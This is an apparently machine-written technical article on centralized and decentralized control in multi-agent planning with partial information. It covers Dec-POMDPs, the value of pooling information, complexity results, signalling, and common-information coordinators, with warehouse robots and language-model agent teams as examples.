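# Centralized and decentralized control in multi-agent planning with partial information

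## Several agents, partial views and two ways to run them

Multi-agent planning is the problem of deciding what several agents should do when they share a task. The agents may be robots, programs or people. In most practical cases they have only partial information, meaning that no agent observes the whole state of the world and different agents observe different parts of it. A team like this can be run in two ways. A central controller can receive the agents' information and choose every agent's task or action. Under decentralized control, each agent chooses its own actions from what it has seen and what the others have told it. Economists and control theorists worked on versions of this choice from the 1950s onward. Roboticists took it up later, and by the mid-2020s it had become an ordinary design decision for people who build software out of language models.

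As of 2025, Amazon had hundreds of thousands of mobile robots working in its warehouses. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) describes a storage floor where many robots share a grid. Each robot docks under a pod (a movable set of shelves), lifts it and carries it between storage and a workstation. A centralized coordinator assigns the jobs.

On a smaller version of that floor, four robots each see only their own aisle. A box has fallen in aisle 3, and an order comes in for a pod just beyond it. With a dispatcher, every robot reports its position and what it sees. The dispatcher learns of the box from robot 3, sends robot 4 to reach the pod from the far end, and holds robot 2 at the crossing so that the two do not meet. Without a dispatcher, robot 2 does not know about the box that robot 3 has seen, and may well set off down the blocked aisle. Robots 2 and 4 may also both go for the pod, since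 neither knows that the other has left. The robots can avoid some of these problems by communicating with each other or by following a rule given to them in advance. Without a dispatcher, a robot that meets the box can also turn round at once instead of reporting it and waiting for a reply.

*Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets* (2025), a review of the field, makes the same division. Under centralized management, a central agent in continuous contact with all the robots calculates the cost of each task and assigns the tasks. Under decentralized management, robots communicate with their neighbors and mostly reach solutions that are only locally optimal, because they lack data from distant robots. That seems a fair summary, though how much a robot loses by lacking distant data depends on what it needs to know. Amazon's engineers trained several models to predict the fleet's movements a minute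 ahead. The predictions of a model given only each robot's surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots, were off by 8.68 meters on average. Those of two much larger models given data on the whole floor were off by 16.11 and 25.02 meters. The models differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the wider view, one of the whole-floor models did better on timing, and predicting traffic differs from directing it. Still, the result fits the idea that much of what matters to a robot happens nearby.

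### From one decision-maker to a team

The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next. On an Amazon warehouse floor, it includes the position, heading, goal location and load that Amazon records for each robot. An *observation* is the information one agent receives about the state, which is often incomplete and sometimes wrong. An *action* is something an agent can do, such as drive forward, rotate, load or wait. A *reward* is a number that scores how well things are going, such as one point for each delivered pod. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an agent's actions based on what it has observed.

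The simplest formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has one agent that sees the whole state. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ and a reward function $R(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the next state $s'$ depends only on the current state $s$ and the action $a$, so the agent has no need to remember how it got there. A policy is then a mapping $\pi: S \to A$, and the best policy is the one that maximizes the expected total reward over $T$ steps:

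$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

(If the process has no fixed end, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 shrinks later rewards, which keeps the sum finite.)

In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees an observation $o$ from a set $\Omega$ instead of the state $s$. It receives $o$ with probability $O(o \mid a, s')$ after it takes action $a$ and the world moves to $s'$. A robot that sees an empty aisle does better if it remembers which aisle it turned into, so the policy maps the agent's whole history $h$ of past actions and observations to its next action.

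The decentralized version, the Dec-POMDP, has become the standard model of a team with one shared reward and separate observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper whose first version dates from 2000, introduced it and proved that solving one optimally is provably intractable in general. Formally it is a tuple $\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, P, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, T \rangle$:

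- $I$ is a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to $n$.
- $S$ is the set of states, with a known starting state or a probability distribution over starting states.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$.
- $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ is the probability of the next state, which depends on what all the agents do.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
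- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive, and $O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation $\mathbf{o} = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$.
- $T$ is the number of steps, or horizon.

A solution is a joint policy, with one rule $\pi_i: H_i \to A_i$ for each agent, where $H_i$ is the set of agent $i$'s own possible histories. With a single agent, the problem reduces to a POMDP.

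*Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) gives a small example in which two agents share a channel that can carry one message per step. At each step, each agent either sends or stays silent. The team earns 1 if a message gets through and 0 if both agents send at once or neither does. Each agent sees its own buffer of waiting messages and a noisy signal of whether a collision has just happened, but not the other agent's buffer. If both agents send whenever they have a message, they collide as soon as both buffers are full, and again on the next step because the messages are still waiting. Taking turns prevents collisions but wastes every turn that falls to an agent with an empty buffer. A controller that could see both buffers could avoid both problems by choosing one agent with a waiting message to send at each step.

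That controller acts in the same world but can use a different kind of policy. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) shows this with the multi-agent POMDP, the model for agents that share all their observations at every step. It has the same tuple as the Dec-POMDP, but a central controller may use a rule $\pi: \mathbf{H} \to \mathbf{A}$, which maps the histories of all the agents together to a joint action. The decentralized team must use $n$ separate rules, each of which takes only one agent's history as input. Whether a problem is centralized therefore depends on which policies the designer can actually put into operation, not on any fact about the floor, the robots or the orders.

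### Three questions inside one word

People use "centralized" to describe three separate things at once: where information is held, who picks the actions, and when the center does its work. The agents may pool all their observations in one place before anyone acts, or each may keep its own. A center can write every agent's policy before the job starts or make decisions while the job runs.

Agents can share all their information and still make their own decisions. For example, every robot could have a live map of the whole floor and still choose its own moves. Amato notes that the multi-agent POMDP doesn't specify who is in control, and suggests separate names for the centrally controlled and decentralized versions because the literature has none. Control can also be split between phases of planning. De Weerdt and Clement (2009), in *Introduction to Planning in Multiagent Systems*, divide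 multi-agent planning into five phases: allocating goals, refining them into subtasks, scheduling, communicating to resolve conflicts, and execution. One agent or a subset of the agents can perform any of these. A dispatcher might assign the jobs and let the robots steer themselves, which makes the system centralized in its first phase but not in its last.

The most confusion is over when control is centralized, during planning or during execution. Bernstein and colleagues described their subject as "centralized planning for distributed agents", meaning that one planner works out all the policies and the agents then act on their own. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents improve their policies by trial and error, adopted the idea as "centralized training for decentralized execution". Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, calls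 the idea "quite vague", knows of no formal definition, and traces it back to the team theory of the 1950s and 1960s. The Multi-Agent Transformer, a well-known method, is often mistaken for an example, but each agent's choice depends on what all the others have observed, so the method needs a center at run time too. The rule to drive on the right is an everyday example of control that is centralized only in advance. An authority sets the rule once, and drivers then hardly need to coordinate with oncoming traffic.

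Four ways of running the warehouse show how the answers combine.

| Case | Information during the work | Authority during the work | Central work beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Pooled with the dispatcher | The dispatcher | Optional |
| Jointly trained robots that act alone | Each robot has only its own history | Each robot | Somebody computes all the policies together |
| Peer-to-peer team | Each robot has its own history and the messages it receives | Each robot | Perhaps a message format or some traffic rules |
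| Independent agents | Each robot has only its own history | Each robot | None, or a division of the floor |

During a shift, jointly trained robots and independent ones have the same information and authority. They differ only in how they were prepared beforehand, but this can change their behavior considerably. For example, jointly trained robots may give way to each other at a crossing without communicating, because one planner designed their rules to work together.

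### Teams of language models

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. A language model agent is a model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, in a loop, choosing each step based on the last result. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the most common way to combine several agents. An *orchestrator* (Anthropic's term is "lead agent") plans the work and gives each *worker* one part to carry out. In Anthropic's system, a worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. It then searches independently in its own context window and sends back condensed findings.

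Such a team has partial information by design, because each worker knows its instructions and what it has found, but not what the other workers have found. The Dec-POMDP fits this setting fairly well. Amato describes recent work by Liu and colleagues in which an agent's observation is the prompt it receives, its action is its complete response, and the horizon is the limit on the number of turns. The orchestrator does not fit neatly into the dispatcher's row of the table. It decides who does what, but it leaves the individual steps to the workers and bases its decisions on their summaries rather than on everything they saw.

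The other rows have counterparts too. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) includes a "shared state" design, in which agents read and write a common store with no coordinator, so they share most of their information but make their own decisions. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a swarm of 45 agents with identical prompts and a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. This is close to a peer-to-peer team, except that a separate arbiter agent ruled on which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and told each one where to look. These agents had no controller while they worked, but a central decision made beforehand shaped their results, since roughly half of the 266 flaws found by the stronger model's swarm were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents.

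These teams are widely used in 2026, especially in programming. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examined the source code of coding agents, found five that let a main agent start others, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In Codex CLI, the model decides when to start a sub-agent, what task to give it and when to collect the result. Models differ widely in how often they use this option. On questions about large codebases, which suit delegation, *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that two Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code started at least one sub-agent in 96.5% and 98.9% of trials, while two Gemini models with a comparable tool did so in 1.1% and 0.3%. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) counted an average of about 134 sub-agents per task for Claude Code on the hard tasks of one benchmark, with a peak of about 25 active at once. Codex generally ran one to three at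 a time. Most of these teams consist of an orchestrator and its workers. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with a defined input and output, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers.

Until private goals are introduced, "team" here means agents that all share the same goal. The Dec-POMDP assumes this, since its observations and actions have a subscript for each agent but its reward $R$ has none. Seuken and Zilberstein contrast it with partially observable stochastic games, where each agent has its own reward function. The assumption is natural for a fleet that belongs to one company. It is more idealized for an orchestrator and its workers, since a worker that tries only to finish its own part is not quite pursuing the team's reward. Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate,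 as the two agents on the message channel do when they collide.

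## What pooling information is worth, and why planning without it is hard

The two agents on the message channel could avoid both collisions and wasted turns if they could report their buffers to each other instantly and without losing reward. Pynadath and Tambe (2011) proved a general version of this in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, first published in 2002. They extended the team model with messages that arrive instantly and without errors but may reduce the team's reward. When messages don't reduce the reward, no rule about what to say beats reporting every observation to everyone.

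A team can earn at least as much reward when its members report everything as when they withhold information or lie. Suppose a team earns some reward without full reporting. If its members reported everything instead, each agent could work out from the reports what its teammates would have said under the old arrangement, and then act exactly as before. The team would earn the same reward, and might use the extra information to earn more.

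### One agent with many hands

Once every agent reports everything, the team faces the multi-agent POMDP described earlier, which is a POMDP with one agent that chooses joint actions. Any policy for this single agent is also a policy for the team, with the same expected reward. Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) deals with the simpler case in which every agent can see the state. The team's problem then becomes an MDP in the same way.

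Agents with identical information can still fail to coordinate if two joint actions are equally good. Two robots that meet head-on in a wide aisle can pass each other if both keep right or both keep left. A dispatcher can choose the side for them. Without a dispatcher they need a convention, and Boutilier discusses both conventions that a designer imposes and ones that agents learn. With a convention, the agents earn the same reward whether a dispatcher issues the orders or each agent works out the joint plan and carries out its own part.

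If each of $n$ agents has $|A|$ actions, the merged agent must choose among $|A|^n$ joint actions. With five actions each (drive forward, rotate left, rotate right, load, wait), two robots have 25 joint actions and ten robots have 9,765,625. The number of joint observations grows in the same way. In *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and Parr (2001) also treated the whole team as one large MDP. They kept it manageable by assuming that each part of the state depends directly on only a few others (a factored structure) and by approximating the value of a state with a sum of simpler functions.

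### The value ordering

Let $V$ stand for the expected total reward of the best policy a team can use. Then for any one problem,

$$V_{\text{separate}} \le V_{\text{messages}} \le V_{\text{pooled}}$$

where the middle term is for a team that can send messages at a price. The left inequality holds because a team with messages can always stay silent. The right one holds because a controller with all the observations can simulate every agent, including the messages they would have sent, and doesn't have to pay for the messages.

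*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011; first published in 2008) covers the cases between pooled and separate information. Each agent sees its own observations at once and everyone else's after a delay of $d$ steps. A delay of zero gives pooled information, and a delay as long as the whole task gives separate information. The paper proves that a longer delay never raises the best achievable value.

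The ordering compares only the best policies, leaving out the computation needed to find them and the communication needed to pool information. It also doesn't cover a dispatcher that receives all information late and still chooses every action. A robot waiting for that dispatcher's orders can't react immediately to a fallen box, as it could in the delayed model, so such a team may do worse than one with no dispatcher.

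### Two lights

Suppose operators A and B sit in separate rooms, each with a switch and a light that the other can't see. Each light is on half the time, independently of the other. If both lights are on, exactly one operator should throw their switch. Otherwise, both should or neither should. A controller who saw both lights and operated both switches could succeed every time by throwing only B's switch when both lights are on and neither switch otherwise.

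Without communication, two numbers describe each operator's rule. Let $a_0$ be 1 if A throws the switch when A's light is off, and 0 if not. Define $a_1$ the same way for when A's light is on, and define $b_0$ and $b_1$ likewise for B.

| A's light | B's light | Switches thrown | The total should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | $a_0 + b_0$ | Even |
| Off | On | $a_0 + b_1$ | Even |
| On | Off | $a_1 + b_0$ | Even |
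| On | On | $a_1 + b_1$ | Odd |

Each of the four numbers appears twice in the four totals, so the totals add up to $2(a_0 + a_1 + b_0 + b_1)$, which is even. Satisfying all four rows would require three even totals and one odd total, which add up to an odd number. So no pair of rules can satisfy all four rows. Since each row comes up a quarter of the time, the operators succeed at most 75% of the time, and they can reach 75% by never touching the switches.

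A coin that both operators can see doesn't help. They could use it to decide which pair of rules to follow, but every pair succeeds at most 75% of the time, so the average over pairs can't be higher. Oliehoek and colleagues use the same kind of argument to prove that every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy with no randomness in it. (Physicists know this puzzle as the CHSH game. Operators who share entangled particles can reach about 85%, but ordinary randomness never gets past 75%.)

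A single one-bit message raises the team's chance of success from 75% to 100%. A tells B whether A's light is on, B throws the switch only if both lights are on, and A never throws it. B doesn't need to report anything back, so the team gets the full value of pooled information without pooling all of it. Sending the message is worthwhile only if the penalty for sending it is less than a quarter of the reward for success.

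That assumes sending a message has a cost in every round. In the message model that Seuken and Zilberstein describe, silence is free, so the operators can let silence mean "off". A then sends a message only when its light is on, which is half of the rounds, so each message is worthwhile if it costs less than half the reward. The expected cost per round must still stay below a quarter of the reward.

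### The tiger problem

The gap can grow when a task has several steps. In the decentralized tiger problem, a standard test that Nair and colleagues introduced in 2003, two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. At each step, each agent listens or opens a door. When both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. Opening either door randomly resets the positions of the tiger and treasure. The agents can't see each other's actions, and they don't find out what was behind the door.

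The reward depends on what they do together:

- Both listen: −2.
- Both open the treasure door: +20.
- Both open the tiger door: −50.
- They open different doors: −100.
- One listens and the other opens the treasure door: +9.
- One listens and the other opens the tiger door: −101.

Oliehoek and colleagues report that the best separate policies earn 5.19 on average over three steps and 4.80 over four. With the same rewards and probabilities, a controller that receives both agents' observations earns an average of 13.02 over three steps and 22.70 over four.

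With three steps, both kinds of team should listen twice and then decide. The controller has four sounds, and it sends both agents to the door that most of them favor, or has the agents listen again if the sounds are split two against two. A separate agent has only its own two sounds, and opens a door only if they agree. Since it doesn't know what its partner heard, it may open a door alone or, worse, open a different door from its partner. The expected reward from the last step is 17.02 for the controller and 9.19 for the separate agents, and the earlier listening reduces each total by 4.

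With four steps, the controller can change its approach. After one round of listening, the two sounds match 74.5% of the time, and when they match they are right 97% of the time, so it is worth opening a door at once and using the remaining two steps on the next tiger. If separate agents each opened a door after one round, they would pick different doors 25.5% of the time, with a penalty of 100. They do best if each listens three times and opens a door only if all three of its own sounds agree. The extra step makes them slightly worse off, because the task doesn't let them stop early and they lose 2 each time they listen.

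### Counting policies

These optimal policies are simple to describe, but a planner has to find them first. A deterministic policy must name an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have had by each step. (It can leave out the agent's own past actions, because the agent can work those out from the policy and its observations.) With $|\Omega|$ possible observations there is one such sequence at the first step, before the agent has observed anything, then $|\Omega|$ at the second, $|\Omega|^2$ at the third, and so on. Over $T$ steps, the number of policies for one agent is

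$$|A|^{(|\Omega|^T-1)/(|\Omega|-1)}$$

In the tiger problem, each agent has three actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, an agent has $1+2+4=7$ possible observation sequences. A policy chooses an action for each sequence, so each agent has $3^7=2{,}187$ policies, and two agents have 4,782,969 joint policies. With four steps, there are 15 sequences per agent and about $2\times10^{14}$ joint policies. With five steps, there are about $4\times10^{29}$ joint policies.

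A good search doesn't have to try every joint policy. Oliehoek and colleagues tested one that builds joint policies a step at a time and drops any that can't beat the best one found so far. Ruling a policy out this way requires an optimistic estimate of the reward still to come. The value ordering guarantees that what the team could earn with pooled information from then on is such an estimate. With this estimate, the search took 0.02 seconds on the three-step tiger problem. On the four-step version, it took about an hour and 40 minutes and went through 560 million partial policies. With a looser estimate, which assumed the agents could see the tiger, the four-step search took five days.

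The number of policies isn't the main difficulty, though, because a controller with pooled information has more of them and can still have an easy problem. In the three-step tiger problem, it has 9 joint actions and 4 joint observations, which gives 21 possible observation sequences and $9^{21}$, or about $10^{20}$, policies. Yet the problem takes only a few lines of arithmetic, because it can be solved in pieces. The controller can summarize everything it has heard in a *belief*, a probability for each state. The best action for a given belief and number of remaining steps doesn't depend on what the controller would have done if it had heard something else, so a planner can start at the last step and work backward.

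Planning is harder when the agents are separate. What an agent should do after hearing the tiger on the left depends on what its partner will do, which depends on what the partner has heard. The agent doesn't know this, so it has to allow for every sequence its partner might have heard and the partner's planned action after each one. Changing one entry in one agent's policy can change the best choice for many entries in the other's. The two lights example has the same problem on a smaller scale. Any three rows of the table are easy to satisfy, but each rule appears in two rows, so changing a rule to satisfy the fourth row breaks one of the others.

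### How hard it gets in the worst case

Bernstein and colleagues made this precise by asking whether any joint policy for a given Dec-POMDP earns an expected total reward of at least a target $K$ over a given horizon no longer than the number of states. They proved that this problem is NEXP-complete with two or more agents. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a program can check in exponential time. A NEXP-complete problem belongs to this class and is as hard as any other problem in it, because every NEXP problem can be quickly translated into it.

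The proof that planning is hard without pooled information starts from a tiling puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. The puzzle is to decide whether a square grid of a given size can be filled with given types of tile, under rules about which types may sit next to or above each other. The grid can be enormous compared with its description, since a side of a billion squares takes only 30 binary digits to write down. In the team version, chance picks two squares and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its own square. The team loses a point if the two answers could not come from one legal tiling, for example because the squares are neighbors and the tiles clash, or because both agents got the same square and named different tiles. The agents can be certain of never losing a point only if they both follow the same complete, legal tiling, so a perfect joint policy exists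 exactly when a legal tiling does.

A controller that could see both squares would have a much easier job, because it would need only two tiles that fit each other rather than a whole tiling. Agents with separate information must agree in advance on their answers to every question either of them might face, and this example seems to me the clearest way to see that.

The theorem implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve Dec-POMDPs in general, because NEXP contains problems that no such algorithm can solve. According to Seuken and Zilberstein, most complexity theorists also strongly believe that some problems in NEXP take more than exponential time. If so, Dec-POMDPs do too in the worst case. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, meaning that they are among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Exact methods for them take exponential time at worst, while trying every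 joint policy in a Dec-POMDP takes doubly exponential time, with an exponential in the exponent.

Pynadath and Tambe worked out how the difficulty of planning changes with what the agents can see and what messages cost. Each table entry gives the complexity class for which the planning problem is complete.

| Messages | Each agent sees the whole state | Pooled observations reveal the state | Pooled observations leave some doubt | Nobody observes anything |
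|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| At a price | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

Free messages make the most difference when the agents' observations together determine the full state. The problem's complexity then drops from NEXP to P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If sending a message carries a penalty, the worst case is as hard as it is without messages, because the penalty may be so high that the agents never send any. In the outer columns, messages don't change the reward either, since the agents have nothing to tell each other.

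The table shows how hard planning is, not how well the team performs. Switching off every sensor moves the planning problem from NEXP to NP, but the team will usually collect less reward. Even a problem in P can take too long to solve in practice, because the planning time is polynomial in the number of states, and a warehouse floor with a few dozen robots has far too many states to enumerate.

### Actions that carry signals

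When agents have separate information, one agent's action can also inform the others. In 1962 the economist Roy Radner studied teams without this effect, in which each member makes one observation and one decision, and no decision affects what anyone else observes. If the uncertain quantities follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and the cost is a convex quadratic function, the best decision rules are linear. Each member multiplies its observation by a constant and adds another constant, and both constants can be found with routine algebra.

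Control engineers knew that linear rules were also best for a single controller with perfect memory, and some conjectured that this held more widely. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, disproved the conjecture with a problem that has only two decisions. A number $x_0$ comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. A mover sees $x_0$ exactly and shifts it by $u_1$, which gives $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$. An estimator then sees $x_1$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and makes a guess $u_2$. The two share the cost

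$$k^2u_1^2 + (x_1-u_2)^2$$

so they want small shifts and accurate guesses.

With $k = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 10$, the mover could leave $x_0$ alone. The noise would then make the estimator's guess wrong by about 1, for an expected cost of about 1. The mover could also shift the number all the way to 0, which would prevent any estimation error, but the shifts would cost 1 on average. The best linear rules do hardly any better, at 0.99. Witsenhausen instead had the mover shift every positive number to +10 and every negative number to −10. Most of these shifts are fairly small, and they cost about 0.40 on average. The estimator then only has to tell +10 from −10, and noise of size 1 almost never makes it mistake one for the other.

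The mover now uses its action to send information to the estimator. This does not help in Radner's teams, because nobody's decision changes what a teammate sees. It is also unnecessary when information is pooled. If the estimator also knew $x_0$, the mover could do nothing, the estimator could guess $x_0$, and the cost would be zero. Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of rules exists but did not find it, and called his own design far from optimal. He expected such effects to matter most where control stations are far apart, as in air traffic and space missions.

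Linear rules can be optimal even when one decision-maker can signal to another. In *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, Bansal and Basar studied a family of two-stage problems that includes Witsenhausen's and found that linear rules are optimal whenever the cost has no term that multiplies the two decisions together. Witsenhausen's cost has such a term, because expanding $(x_0+u_1-u_2)^2$ gives $-2u_1u_2$.

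Robots can signal in the same way. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011; first published in 2004) gives the example of two robots that need to meet. They agree beforehand that if robot 1 sees robot 2 at a certain location, they will meet at one place, and otherwise at another. Robot 2 can then choose the meeting place by going to that location or staying away from it. A planner for such a team has to consider how each action changes the world and what teammates who see its effects will learn from it.

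### Easier classes

The same paper picks out features that can make decentralized planning easier:

- **Independent transitions.** The state splits into one part per agent, and each part changes only through that agent's actions. Two rovers that drive around separately satisfy this, but two rovers that push the same obstacle from opposite sides do not.
- **Independent observations.** What an agent observes depends only on its own part of the state and its own actions. A rover whose flashlight changes what another rover can see breaks this condition.
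- **Joint full observability.** The agents' observations together determine the state. A Dec-POMDP with this property is called a Dec-MDP.
- **Local full observability.** Each agent knows its own part of the state for certain.
- **Goal-oriented behavior.** Every action has a cost, and the team receives a reward only if it has reached a goal state by the end.

One of these alone may not help much, since Dec-MDPs are NEXP-complete too. Goldman and Zilberstein proved that with the first three combined, each agent knows its own part of the state, and its best policy needs only that part and the current time. For a robot that moves among 16 squares for ten steps, such a policy needs 160 entries, while a general policy needs one for each of about 73 billion possible sequences of observations. A computer can write down and check a joint policy of this simpler kind in polynomial time, so the planning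 problem falls from NEXP to NP or below. For some goal-oriented problems within this group, the paper gives algorithms that find the best policies in polynomial time.

If, in addition, the team's reward is the sum of a separate reward for each agent, the problem separates into $n$ ordinary MDPs. Each agent can solve its own, and pooling information adds no value. A warehouse is close to this case when each robot has its own aisles and orders, but less so when robots' paths cross or two robots could serve the same order.

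### What the hardness results leave open

NEXP-completeness describes how hard the worst cases get as problems grow, so a designer can't use it to judge how hard a particular warehouse problem is. Finding a nearly optimal policy is also NEXP-complete, as Sokota (2020) notes in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*. But Sokota's method found an optimal joint policy in most runs on two games, a trading game and a cut-down version of bridge. These had up to tens of thousands of states and hundreds of actions, orders of magnitude more than the shared-reward games that earlier work had solved exactly. The method builds on common information, which lets a planner treat a team as a single agent even when its members observe different things. Two games are a small sample, but they show that size alone doesn't make a problem intractable.

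Smaller tests gave similar results. Oliehoek and colleagues also tried a shortcut that goes through the steps once and keeps only the one or two most promising partial policies at each. With estimates based on pooled or slightly delayed information, it found the optimal policy in every problem they tested, although all of these had two agents and only a few steps. One of the problems has two firefighters and three houses in a row. In the best three-step plan, one firefighter starts at the middle house to keep the fire from spreading to either side. The other goes to an end house, stays if it sees flames, and goes to the opposite end if it doesn't. A person could probably have found this plan without a search, but could not have proved that it was the best.

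## Planning together and acting apart

Even when agents can't pool their observations during a task, one planner can prepare all their policies beforehand. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016), in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, call this "centralized planning for decentralized control", and the searches on the tiger problem worked this way. The planner doesn't know what the agents will observe, but it can choose policies that work well together. This is still hard because each agent's best action depends on what its partner has heard.

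### A coordinator with only common information

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, turned this into a problem with one decision-maker. They split each agent's information into common and private information. Common information is what every agent knows and knows that the others know, which in their model is the content of a shared memory. Private information is the agent's latest observation and any earlier observations and actions it remembers but hasn't shared.

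Now imagine a coordinator who can read the shared memory but has none of the private information. It can't simply order an agent to act, because the right action may depend on something only the agent has seen. It gives each agent a *prescription* instead, which is a function from private information to action, such as "turn round if you see a box, and otherwise drive on". Each step then goes as follows:

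1. The coordinator forms a belief $\Pi$ from the common information and its own past prescriptions. The belief gives a probability to every combination of the state and the agents' private information.
2. It uses the belief to choose one prescription $\gamma_i$ for each agent.
3. Each agent applies its prescription to its private information $p_i$ and takes the action $a_i = \gamma_i(p_i)$.
4. The agents add to the shared memory whatever a fixed protocol tells them to, and the coordinator updates its belief.

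The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP. Its hidden state is the state of the world plus everyone's private information, its actions are sets of prescriptions, and its observations are the new entries in the shared memory. A planner can therefore work backward from the last step, as it can for a controller with pooled information.

Nobody has to act as the coordinator while the team works, because the coordinator's calculation uses only common information. Every agent can do the calculation and get the same answer, provided they all break ties in the same way. Conversely, any joint policy can be rewritten as a strategy for the coordinator. Once the common information is fixed, each agent's policy becomes a prescription, a function of its private information alone. Nayyar and colleagues use these two conversions to prove that the best coordinator and the best decentralized team do equally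 well.

### The two lights again

In the two lights puzzle the operators have no common information, so the coordinator must choose their prescriptions without seeing either light. Each operator has four possible prescriptions: never throw the switch, always throw it, throw it if the light is on, or throw it if the light is off. There are therefore 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. By the earlier argument about odd and even totals, every pair fails in either one or three of the four cases. Reversing A's action in every case swaps successes and failures, so eight pairs succeed 75% of the time and the other eight 25%. The coordinator can pick one of the better eight, but it can't beat 75%, because it has no information that the operators lack.

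A's one-bit message helps because it makes the state of A's light common information. The coordinator can then give B a different prescription for each state.

Common information also shortens the search. Suppose both operators can see a third light in the corridor. Each operator must then plan for four combinations of lights and has $2^4 = 16$ rules to choose from, so there are 256 pairs of rules. The coordinator can treat the two states of the corridor light separately and compare 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, or 32 in all. Nayyar and colleagues use an example with the same numbers.

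The number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the amount of private information. A robot with five actions and four possible private observations has $5^4 = 625$ prescriptions. Two such robots have 390,625 pairs of prescriptions, while a dispatcher with pooled information would have only 25 joint actions to compare. Sokota gives this exponential growth as the reason the approach doesn't carry over directly from toy games to large ones.

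### Delayed sharing

Even when agents share information only after a delay of $s$ steps (*delayed sharing*), each agent's private information is limited to its last $s$ observations and last $s-1$ actions, however long the task has run. The belief $\Pi$ covers everything older.

In the tiger problem, only the sounds need counting. There are $2^s$ possible sequences of private sounds, and the coordinator's choice at each step grows like this:

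| Delay in steps | Private sound sequences | Prescriptions per agent | Pairs of prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 81 |
| 2 | 4 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 6,561 | 43,046,721 |

Agents can also share information periodically, so that their private information builds up between exchanges and none remains after each one. The tutorial *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists several such arrangements that control theorists had treated separately before the common information approach covered them all.

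The approach places two conditions on memory. The shared memory must never lose anything, or the coordinator couldn't update its belief correctly. What agents keep privately also must not depend on the shared memory. Otherwise, the coordinator would have to include the whole shared memory in its hidden state, which would then grow at every step. A team of language models breaks the first condition if its shared log outgrows the context window and old entries drop out.

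### Occupancy states

If the agents share nothing at all, the coordinator receives no observations, and its belief depends only on the prescriptions it has already chosen. Dibangoye and colleagues plan with a belief of this kind, which they call an *occupancy state*. It gives the probability of every combination of the state and the agents' histories. After both agents in the tiger problem have listened once, it looks like this:

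| What the agents heard | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both heard it on the left | 36.125% | 1.125% |
| They heard different sides | 12.75% | 12.75% |
| Both heard it on the right | 1.125% | 36.125% |

The planner can fill in this probability table before the agents start. It then chooses each agent's rule for the next step, and those rules, together with the current table, determine the next table. This turns the Dec-POMDP into a deterministic MDP whose states are probability tables and whose actions are sets of rules, one for each agent.

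This helps because the expected reward of any fixed plan is an average weighted by the probabilities in the table, so the value of the best plan is the maximum of many linear functions of those probabilities. A plan the solver worked out for one table also gives a guaranteed minimum on the best value for every other table at that step, so the solver doesn't have to start again each time. POMDP solvers already used this property.

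Choosing the rules for all the agents at once still takes a lot of computation. In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) had the planner choose one agent's rule at a time, although the agents still act simultaneously. The plan is still optimal because, with two agents, the planner can find the best pair of rules by matching each rule for agent 1 with the best accompanying rule for agent 2, then choosing the best of these pairs. The worst-case complexity of one planning operation falls from doubly exponential to polynomial in the size of the table, but the planner needs $n$ times as many operations for $n$ agents.

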